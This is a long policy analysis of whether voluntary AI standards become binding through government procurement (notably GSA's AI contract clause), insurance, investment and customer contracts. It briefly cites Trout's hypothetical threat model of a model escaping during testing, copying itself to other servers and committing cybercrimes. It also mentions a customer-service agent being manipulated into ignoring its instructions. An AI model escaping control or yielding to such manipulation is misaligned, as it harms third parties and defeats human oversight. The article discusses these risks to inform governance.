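# Do AI standards bind developers without a law? Evidence from procurement, insurance, investment and customer contracts

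## AI standards and the four channels that could make them bind

An AI standard is a published, voluntary specification of how to build, test or manage AI systems. Standards bodies, public agencies and private organisations all issue them, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal. A voluntary standard can still become hard to avoid if the people a company needs to do business with insist on it. In AI, four groups could do so: government buyers, insurers, investors and business customers. Whether they do depends partly on contracts and partly on bargaining power. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), may be much harder to push than the many firms that build on their models.

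### Three standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers an organisation's policies, roles and processes, not the measured behaviour of its products. Its text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems against them and picks controls, which are measures that hold a risk steady or reduce it. It must compare its controls with a reference list in an annex, but it may leave out a listed control if it records why in a statement of applicability. Management then approves the plan and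 accepts the remaining risk. None of these steps sets a score that a model must reach, so two companies that accept quite different levels of risk can both conform.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. According to NIST's FAQ, Congress directed the agency to develop a voluntary framework, and organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions in the companion Playbook as they like. The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001. For instance, a NIST table matches the framework's item on how much risk management an organisation needs with ISO's clauses on assessing and treating risk. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF has no official certificate. NIST certifies nobody against it, as the compliance vendor Modulos points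 out, so a company that reports following it is often relying on its own assessment. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is also being revised, which matters to anyone who cites the framework in a contract without naming a version.

(A note on vocabulary: in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Leong reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). Newer US documents therefore speak of SI. The AI RMF keeps its old name on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's retitled topic page.)

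AIUC-1 is a newer and narrower standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm that ties the standard to insurance, published it in 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, an assessment starts by settling which agents it will cover and typically takes four to eight weeks. The *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page from BSI, a British certification company, describes a mix of structured audit and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC-1 therefore examines the product more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. However, the company that wrote AIUC-1 also approves its auditors, while separate accreditation bodies oversee ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

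### What an audit and a certificate establish

ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. A company can audit itself, a customer can audit its supplier, or a body independent of both can do the audit. Certification requires an independent body, which examines the company's management system and issues a certificate if it conforms to the standard.

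The rules for these certifiers date only from July 2025, when ISO and IEC published *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). The stricter rules bar a certifier from advising a client on managing AI or running the client's internal audits under any name. The experience requirements are looser. An auditor needs four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. Clients may declare material off limits, including source code and raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can still do an adequate audit, and if it cannot, the audit waits until the client grants access. Follow-up audits take place after certification, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

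A buyer who receives such a certificate should first check its scope, meaning the products, sites and activities that the auditor examined, because it can cover far less than the whole company. When a business unit belongs to a larger group, "organization" in ISO/IEC 42001 refers only to the part inside the scope. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), of the certification firm Schellman, write in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that a client ends up certifying "a very explicit scope", with the AI systems and components listed by name. The certification applies to the company's management system, not its models, and every certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

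### The companies behind one product

Fin is a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. A retailer might use it to answer shoppers' questions and, with the right permissions, to change an order or an account. Products like this usually involve several companies. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model, and a cloud host runs the model in its data centres. An application company, such as Intercom, adds instructions, tools and safeguards and sells the finished service to the retailer, which offers it to customers. The chain can be shorter, since some application companies train their own models and some frontier developers sell directly to retailers. A downstream deployer is any company that builds products on, or runs its business with, a model that someone else trained, so the term can cover both the application company and the retailer.

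The company that a customer has a contract with is not always the one responsible for a failure. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* page lists several ways a service agent can go wrong, including leaking data between conversations, obeying a user who manipulates it into ignoring its instructions, and failing to hand a case to a human. An application company can fix a bad handover itself, but how easily a user can manipulate the agent depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

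ISO/IEC 42001 allows for this division of labour. An organisation must determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer of AI, and that role can determine how far each requirement applies. Manimbo and Sigman add that a provider may share responsibility for some controls with the developer of the model. An application company can therefore earn a certificate for its own part of the work without an auditor visiting the developer. For the requirements to reach the developer too, a customer or supplier has to pass them up the supply chain, usually through a flow-down, a contract term that obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers.

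### The four channels

Government procurement is the oldest and most visible of the channels. A public body that buys AI can write a standard into its tender and turn away bidders who do not meet it. Public bodies often publish their purchasing rules, so outsiders can read what they require, but it is much harder to find out whether officials ever enforce those requirements.

Insurers could make a standard bind through underwriting, in which they decide whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. An insurer could charge a company with a certificate a lower premium, or refuse to cover a company without one. It could also take the easier option of adding an exclusion, a policy term that removes a kind of loss from cover. If it excludes AI losses, it no longer needs to consider which standard its client follows.

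Investors check a company before committing money, a process called due diligence, and they can attach conditions to their investment. Their influence should be greatest when a company needs cash and has few investors to choose from.

Business customers use questionnaires before a purchase and contract terms after it. Manimbo and Sigman write that customers and investors are beginning to ask for proof of responsible AI, and they present ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and AIUC-1 as credible ways to supply it. Their account is decent evidence that this demand exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because Schellman sells audits and so hears mostly from firms that receive such requests.

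### Where the law comes in

Governments can set terms for AI developers as customers or as lawmakers. When a government sets terms as a buyer, they bind only the companies that want to sell to it, and a developer that dislikes them can forgo the revenue. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) bind the companies within their scope whether or not they sell to public bodies.

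In March 2026 CEN, the European standards committee, approved the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard and gave national standards bodies until September to adopt it. This requirement applies only to the standards bodies. European companies can still ignore the standard unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it.

Legal and commercial pressure are hard to separate in practice, mostly because companies anticipate legislation. A firm may adopt a voluntary standard because it expects a similar law and wants to spread the cost, or because it hopes to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. In September 2026, for example, six AI companies signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Leong describes the accord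 as non-binding and notes that it includes testing by independent evaluators. Yet according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, the White House was already considering whether to turn the accord into regulation. If one of those companies hires an outside auditor next year, observers will not be able to tell from the hiring alone whether the reason was a customer, the accord or the prospect of regulation.

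Legislators can also reward a voluntary standard without requiring it. Modulos notes that alignment with the NIST AI RMF can support a company's defence under the Texas law HB 149. In February 2026, Manimbo and Sigman described a similar role for ISO/IEC 42001 in Colorado's AI Act.

Regulators can put pressure on one company by supervising another. The OCC (2026), the agency that supervises US national banks, includes third-party and vendor risk in a framework for examining how banks use AI. A bank that expects questions from its examiner has good reason to put matching terms into its suppliers' contracts. The supplier sees an ordinary commercial clause, even though the bank added it because of its regulator. Cases like this show that contracts can pass a standard from one company to another, but they are weak evidence that customers would demand one without pressure from a regulator.

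### Four degrees of reach, and a counterfactual

A standard can be in a contract for years without changing anything. Its influence therefore has four degrees, depending on whether a buyer, insurer or investor names the standard, requires it, has an independent party check compliance, or gets the company to change what it does.

Tarnbrook, a small hypothetical company, sells hospitals an AI agent that books appointments, built on a frontier developer's model. A hospital group issues a tender that mentions "recognised frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001" in its background section. Tarnbrook replies with a paragraph about its commitment to responsible AI and does not change its practices.

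A year later the group writes conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 into the contract and reserves the right to cancel if Tarnbrook falls short. However, Tarnbrook declares its own conformity, and nobody checks whether the declaration is true.

At the next renewal, the group demands a certificate from an accredited certifier that covers the booking agent. An independent auditor reads the risk assessments and finds that Tarnbrook switches to each new version of the underlying model on the day of its release, without assessing what might go wrong. Tarnbrook could satisfy the auditor by doing little more than writing a procedure and filing it. The standard would change Tarnbrook's practice, and make a difference to patients, only if the company started testing every new version on awkward bookings and held back, for example, one that kept losing patients' requests for an interpreter.

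Even then, Tarnbrook might have done this anyway. If its engineers had planned the same tests months before the audit, after a bad release, the certificate would record a good practice that it did not cause. This is a problem for ISO/IEC 42001 because many of the companies that seek certification already run similar systems for information security. Manimbo and Sigman say that such companies can sometimes adapt their existing processes easily instead of building new ones. That makes certification cheaper, but it also means that a new certificate may reflect only a small change.

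Contract texts can show that a buyer named or required a standard, and a certificate can show that somebody checked for compliance. Showing that the buyer's demand caused a developer to change its practices requires other evidence: whether the change came before or after the demand, what similar companies did when no customer asked, or what happened once a customer stopped asking.

In this case, Tarnbrook ran the tests and delayed the upgrade, while the frontier developer did nothing. To make the developer test differently, the hospital group would need Tarnbrook to pass the duty up the supply chain to the developer. Tarnbrook would have very little bargaining power because it is one small customer among a great many.

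## When buyers, insurers and investors can enforce a standard

Tarnbrook's lack of bargaining power is one case of a calculation that applies in all four channels. A firm complies with a voluntary standard when the profit that depends on compliance exceeds the cost of complying. Let B be the profit that a buyer, insurer or investor could take away, q the chance that breaking the standard would actually lead to that loss, and C the cost of compliance. The firm complies when

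q × B > C

q is low if outsiders cannot tell who follows the standard. It is also low if the buyer has no alternative supplier, because then its threat to leave is not credible, however much it spends. C depends on what the standard requires, which can range from some paperwork to delaying a product.

### What a buyer cannot see

A hospital that watches a demonstration of a booking agent cannot tell how many requests for an interpreter the agent will lose over a year, or what the seller tested before release. If buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, they will pay both the same price, and the careful seller will earn nothing from the money it spent on testing. The problem is worse for some buyers than others. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well from public benchmarks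 and reviews, while a business that deploys AI widely faces consequences that are hard to foresee.

A certificate can act as a signal, something buyers can see and use to judge a quality they can't. The economist Michael Spence described how signals work in 1973, using education as the signal and employers as the buyers. A signal works only if it costs good firms less than bad ones. Suppose a certificate brings in $500,000 of extra profit. A careful firm that already tests its product pays $200,000 for the audit and the paperwork. A careless firm would have to build a testing programme first, at a total cost of $900,000, so it doesn't get certified, and buyers can trust the certificate. But if the auditor reads only written policies, the careless firm can get certified for a total of $250,000. Both firms then do so, and buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

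A careless firm can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 by setting itself loose risk criteria. The adversarial testing in AIUC-1 should widen the gap in certification costs between careless and careful firms, provided the testers are willing to fail a paying client. But a large company with a compliance department may certify more cheaply than a careful start-up, in which case the certificate is mostly evidence of the supplier's size rather than its care.

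When every firm holds a certificate, buyers can no longer use it to rank suppliers. The standard has still raised the minimum level of care if careless firms had to do real work to get certified.

Insurance could make the signal more reliable. An insurer that covers a careless firm has to pay the claims, while an auditor that certifies one risks its reputation. Trout therefore regards insurers as credible judges of safety. A signal also has to cost careless firms more than careful ones, and premiums that rise with risk create that difference. Insurance has these effects only for the losses that the policy covers.

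### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, build a broader argument on the information problem. They begin with the observation that companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure or control its risks. They call this a market failure, since nobody prices either the risk to the adopting firm or the harm to outsiders. To show how risk enters a business decision, they use a standard formula for risk-adjusted value:

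RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the expected return on an AI investment, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is the decision-maker's aversion to risk. The investment is worth E(X) − λσ(X) to the decision-maker. If two AI projects each have an expected return of $10 million, but σ is $2 million for one and $6 million for the other, then with λ at 1 they are worth $8 million and $4 million, and the decision-maker strongly prefers the safer project. In a boom, λ might fall to 0.1. The projects would then be worth $9.8 million and $9.4 million, so safety would hardly affect the choice.

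Tomei and colleagues then let risk aversion depend on I, the gap in information between AI companies and everyone else:

λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(sI)

Here λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion under full transparency. Poorly informed investors are too cautious if s is positive and too bold if it is negative. The paper does not estimate s, but the sign matters because better disclosure would make bold investors more careful, and so raise the reward for safety, whereas it would reassure cautious ones and mainly speed up adoption. Another limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that E(X) counts private returns and so excludes harm to third parties unless somebody makes the firm pay for it.

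The paper therefore proposes that insurers price AI risk, set conditions for cover and exclude risks they cannot accept. For society-wide incidents, they could sell catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster losses on to investors in the capital markets. Buyers should set risk benchmarks in advance and give products that meet them easier access to contracts. This proposal is modelled on the US 510(k) process, which speeds approval of medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The paper includes large private buyers, citing the influence of Walmart and Apple over their suppliers. Investors should examine a company's models, data and risk controls before committing money. Independent auditors would check the claims that insurers, buyers and investors rely on.

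All of this requires comparable information, so Tomei and colleagues' central proposal is standardised disclosure. AI companies would report, for example, where their training data came from, how much computing power they used for safety work each quarter, and what adversarial tests found. Start-ups would disclose less. The paper cites research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could move a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%.

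The potential sums are large. By the paper's estimate, 1% of the money in hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds would come to about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. The two are not comparable, as the paper acknowledges, since investors who prefer safer companies still seek a return, unlike grant-makers.

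The case studies show that markets can discipline a company after a visible failure or when one buyer dominates, but the proposals need a broader claim. Zoom, the video-call company, brought in outside security auditors only after its weaknesses had drawn public scrutiny. BP's investors demanded changes after the 2010 oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and settlements. NASA could impose strict requirements on the Apollo contractors because it was almost the only buyer of moon rockets. Insurance premiums can also change behaviour, as when commercial property owners fitted new roofs to get better rates. It is less clear that markets can discipline a frontier developer that has had no disaster and has many customers. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone are enough, and they warn of "safety washing", in which companies comply superficially, as some did when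 funds began to screen for environmental and social performance.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance can also make firms less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect, and answers in two steps.

First, something must already be causing firms to take too little care, or insurers have nothing to correct. Trout finds less to correct in product accidents, which hurt customers, because customers punish unsafe products by leaving, and far more in catastrophic accidents (above $100 million) that hurt third parties. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never chose the product, so they cannot punish the developer by leaving.

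| Why a firm may take too little care | Trout's assessment of frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Its assets would not cover the damage | Very unlikely for the largest technology companies at $20 billion; plausible for many start-ups |
| It is racing rivals for market share | Strong |
| Rivals benefit from its safety research | Strong |
| Rivals share the reputational damage from its accidents | Strong |
| It expects the government to rescue it | Growing, though a public backlash after an accident would push the other way |
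| It is overconfident about rare disasters | Strong, in a young industry with many start-ups |

The first row concerns firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning they lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause. Earlier work, including Trout's own, had treated this as the industry's main problem. Trout tested it against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and was surprised to find it less important than the race for market share. The finding looks stronger now for at least one developer. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt several start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception because it could raise more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026).

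As evidence of the race, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The reports are better evidence, because the survey measures what researchers want and cannot show how much care would be optimal.

In the second step, insurers must find it worthwhile to make their clients safer. They can do so by pricing each client's risk, inspecting its work, funding safety research or making a standard a condition of cover. According to Trout, they try hardest with a few large policies, and industry insiders said that those with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers do better than generalists, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. An insurer with few competitors also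 has more reason to fund safety research, because rivals cannot take the benefit. Clear and strict liability also matters, because where fault is hard to prove, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for accident prevention.

Frontier AI meets the condition about size, since a handful of rich companies would hold the policies, but it does badly on most of the others. The technology changes quickly, there is almost no loss data or relevant case law, and ordinary policies leave out much of the catastrophic risk. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce risk. Trout accepts that pricing individual companies will be difficult but replies that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment, would make reckless expansion more expensive. Such premiums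 could plausibly limit how much AI a company deploys, but they would do little to enforce standards, because the company would pay the same whether or not it took precautions. To enforce a standard, the insurer would have to make it a condition of cover.

Nuclear power is Trout's main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators set up their own inspection body. Their mutual insurer now requires membership and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. However, the operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened, and federal regulators, who could revoke licences, also backed the arrangement.

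### Why Trout wants a mandate

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory. One is a broad mandate, which would require many developers and downstream deployers to carry modest cover of around $100 million for all kinds of harm. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would comply through pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and so are not independent of the company they are supposed to check.

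Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would carry at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover critical infrastructure failures and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which insurers usually exclude. Developers could not use a pure captive to meet the requirement, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

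No such cover is on sale today. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few of them might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. At the top rate, $300 million of cover would cost $30 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Under Trout's proposal, governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If developers did not form one, governments would threaten to make insurers offer cover through a joint pool at higher premiums. A later post, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), puts the mutual first and keeps compulsory cover as the fallback.

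Without a mandate, overconfident developers will buy too little catastrophe cover, insurers will offer too little, and the richest developers can insure themselves. A standard written into an insurance policy cannot bind a developer that has no policy, and a developer covered by a captive insurer, which it owns, is in effect setting its own conditions. For smaller product accidents, Trout sees both supply of and demand for insurance and finds little reason for governments to step in. If this is right, insurers acting alone could enforce standards against everyday product failures but would do little about the disasters that frontier models might cause.

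Trout is now a research fellow at AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, and AIUC has an obvious interest in the idea that insurers make AI safer. According to the post, Trout finished the research before joining, and the paper names the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative as its supporters. The proposal also doesn't especially suit AIUC, because Trout rejects the broad mandate, which would create many new customers for firms that help to insure AI.

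### An illustrative comparison of costs

Suppose a management-system certificate costs a frontier developer $300,000, including staff time, and a testing rule delays a release, losing the developer a tenth of one month's revenue. Both figures are assumptions. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), or about $2.7 billion a month. At that rate, the delay would cost about $270 million in sales, 900 times the cost of the certificate.

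If an insurer takes 20% off a $1 million premium for companies that comply, they save $200,000 a year. That would cover two-thirds of the cost of the certificate in the first year, but less than a thousandth of the cost of the delay.

A developer that sells less also spends less on running its models, so it loses less profit than revenue. This applies both to sales lost through the delay and to sales lost when customers leave, so if the profit margin is the same on both, the two losses can be compared by revenue alone. The developer should accept the delay if the customers who would otherwise leave are worth more than $270 million in revenue. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they would find out and leave, the threshold rises to about $1.1 billion.

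Even $270 million is only 1.7% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. Customers who together provided 2% of its sales could in principle force the delay if they all insisted on it and were prepared to leave. But coordination is a bigger obstacle than money, because if a thousand customers spend $270,000 each, every one of them would prefer the others to make the threat.

The cost of a delay could be well above or below a tenth of a month's revenue. Existing models continue to earn money while a new one waits, so the loss might be small. But a rival's release could take customers permanently. Revenue was also growing so fast that a half-year average understates the later months. It was $1.16 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned that delaying, restricting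 or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is some evidence that delays can hurt a developer, but not of how much.

### Three predictions

If the cost of compliance matters this much, standards that are cheap to meet should spread and expensive ones should not. Management-system certificates should become common among developers, while contract terms that let a customer delay a release should be rare. Several releases postponed because customers' contracts required more testing would be evidence against this prediction. A postponement alone would not be, because Anthropic's filing also allows for delays based on the company's own evaluations.

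This prediction assumes that safety only adds costs, but it often improves the product too. Trout points out that a developer would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals if it solved hallucination, the tendency of models to present invented claims as fact. Expensive testing could therefore spread wherever it makes a product noticeably better. This is a good objection for everyday reliability, although developers have reason to test for that even without a standard. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because customers would not notice the improvement.

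Pressure is also likely to weaken further up the supply chain, where a few developers sell to many deployers. A retailer can replace its application company fairly easily, but the application company has only a few frontier developers to choose from. If they all refuse a term, it has to go without the term or use a weaker model. Contracts near the end customer are therefore likely to contain demanding requirements, while contracts with frontier developers are likely to contain mostly the developer's own terms.

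Even when there are few suppliers, they can compete fiercely, and a developer racing for market share may badly want to stop a rival from winning a large account. Some buyers are also enormous. Tomei and colleagues put the annual budget of the US military at $916 billion. And a single certificate can satisfy thousands of customers, so its cost per customer falls as the developer grows. These points are persuasive for standards that cost little to meet, and frontier developers may well be among the first to certify. They are less convincing for a standard that slows releases, because the same competition makes delays expensive.

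The third prediction is that catastrophic harm will go largely unpriced, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. A developer that could pay only $112.4 billion, the amount Anthropic has in cash, would bear about $112 million of that. A safeguard that cost $270 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the developer only $56 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to adopt it. An insurer with a $500 million limit would save just $250,000 a year, too little to fund a meaningful discount. Consistent with this prediction, Anthropic warns in its filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes.

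The calculation leaves out the future profits that owners would lose in a bankruptcy, which for a fast-growing developer could be worth far more than its cash. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes more care than a fully solvent firm would if it mainly fears bankruptcy through liability, and less if it mainly fears commercial failure. Trout thinks the second case describes many AI start-ups. Anthropic's cash makes commercial failure less of a threat than it was in 2025, so its incentives may have shifted towards care. But a developer with those incentives could choose its own precautions instead of following a published standard.

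## What government purchasing rules require of AI suppliers

Government purchasing rules differ in whether they name an AI standard, what proof a supplier must give, whether they bind the model's developer or only the seller, and who checks compliance.

The most detailed example is GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. GSA circulated a first draft in March 2026. In June it published a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until 3 August. According to the law firm Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, GSA announced the final text on 28 September and the clause took effect on 19 October.

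GSA issued the final version as a class deviation, a policy that departs from its published regulations before formal rulemaking has changed them. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule. The clause is mandatory for new contracts within its scope. Contracting officers, who award and manage contracts, decide whether to add it to existing ones.

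### The March draft

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) named an AI standard, allowing the government to request system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". The requirement was weak because the contractor only had to hand over documents it already had, and nobody independent had to check them. The framework's suggestions are also optional, so an official would have struggled to show that a document was inconsistent with them.

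The draft did not mention ISO/IEC 42001. It required a supplier to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether it had modified or configured its AI system to comply with a commercial framework or one from outside the US federal government. A company that had added safeguards to pass AIUC-1 would probably have had to report them. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not have had to report it, since the certificate does not cover the product itself. The draft gave the supplier no credit in either case.

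Robbins, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for GSA Contractors* that the clause covered AI that a contractor used while doing the work as well as AI that it supplied to the government. The contractor was also responsible for every "service provider", meaning any outside company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI. In an example from Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would be certifying that the tool's AI provider complied with every provision.

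A company of that size has little chance of finding out whether this is true. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, federal contractors typically cannot see or control their AI providers' training data, model architecture or development processes. The March draft covered the frontier developer on paper, but in practice it left the seller with the legal risk of the developer's conduct and no new power over the developer.

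One provision also conflicted with developers' own safety rules. It barred the AI system from refusing a government request because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies", although it did not require anyone to retrain the model. The draft also included a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose, a phrase that also matters in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses. GSA pulled back from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The episode is a warning that a buyer powerful enough to demand more safeguards through procurement can also use that power to demand fewer.

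### The June draft and the argument over who should comply

GSA's second draft was narrower, applying only when a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, would process government data. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, the draft excluded LLMs embedded in common commercial products and LLM features incidental to the purchase. GSA also tried to bind the supply chain more precisely by dividing companies into developers, which train models; operators, which host them; integrators, which adapt them to a particular use; and service providers.

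Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe four flow-down clauses in the draft, including one for LLM developers, that would extend duties to companies with no government contract of their own. GSA took its definitions of the roles in these clauses from an appendix to the NIST AI RMF. It therefore used the framework to help identify which companies would have duties, a much narrower use than setting out how those companies should manage risk.

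Contractors thought the new draft was better but still wanted changes, as Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported in July. Much of the argument was about which company should do the work:

- CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, objected that the clause assumed the seller owned the model, when most sellers only integrate or use one.
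- PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for others to download. A contractor that downloads them may have no negotiated contract in which to put the government's terms.
- BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers. It argued that service providers would be unlikely to be able to comply unless they built and ran custom systems for the government.
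- Nvidia took nearly the opposite view. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, in a comment that Will quotes.

Nvidia publishes models that other companies run, so it would benefit from a rule that exempted developers who never see the data. Its argument is also reasonable, because a company that never receives a veteran's medical file cannot leak it. BSA's position makes more sense for risks that depend on training. The two sides were in effect arguing about different risks, and GSA was trying to cover both with one clause.

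GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule over the summer. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, the data-analysis company, asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Companies rarely fight terms that they expect to ignore, so the response is decent evidence that federal purchasing rules matter to them, though not that AI standards do. The complaints that *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) put first were about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles", a set of rules on truthfulness and political neutrality from a 2025 executive order.

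### What the final clause requires

Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final text includes changes industry groups had asked for.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI supplied to the government or used in doing the work | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental features | LLM products that the government is buying, if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
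| Companies behind the seller | Seller answers for all of them | Duties depend on role, with a flow-down clause for developers | Duties pass only to companies that do AI work and handle government data |
| Use of the NIST AI RMF | Documentation consistent with it, on request | Definitions of supply-chain roles | No duty to follow it in the published summaries |
| Costs of removing the AI after termination for cause | Seller pays reasonable costs | Officer sets a cap in advance | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

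*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), gives the fullest summary of the clause. The clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products, but it does not apply when the supplier uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. This is a real concession from suppliers, since frontier developers normally sell on their own terms.

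Neither Wiley's summary nor Will's report mentions any duty to follow the NIST AI RMF or conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Only the NIST framework's terminology seems to remain. The final flow-down rule refers to AI design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring, which are categories of work in the same NIST appendix that GSA drew on in June. Wiley also mentions NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, but GSA cites it to help define open-source components.

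A contractor proves compliance by passing the clause down to its subcontractors, collecting their attestations and documenting its due diligence. An attestation is a company's own written statement that it complies, like the declaration Tarnbrook gave the hospital group before it needed a certificate.

GSA already accepts a standard as proof of cloud security. FedRAMP is the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, usually after an independent assessor has tested them. Under the June draft, a contractor that complied with FedRAMP also satisfied the rule on keeping government data separate from other customers' data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. GSA could have included a similar provision for an AI certificate. It may have judged that existing certificates reveal too little about a model's behaviour, or it may have put data protection first. The clause's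 title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", suggests the second explanation.

### How the flow-down rule treats a frontier developer

Under the final rule, a company upstream of the seller has to accept the clause only if it does some of the AI work listed above on the model in question and is a "subcontractor". Wiley reports that this term now covers any company that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A frontier developer always does some of the listed AI work, but whether it handles government data depends on how it sells.

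If an agency buys a chatbot subscription directly from the developer, the developer is the contractor, and the whole clause binds it without any flow-down.

If the agency instead buys the same model through a cloud host that runs it on the host's own servers, the host is the contractor. If the developer never receives the agency's prompts or the model's answers, it does not handle government data, so the host does not have to pass the clause on to it. The host might have to do so if the developer received logs to investigate abuse or help with a technical fault.

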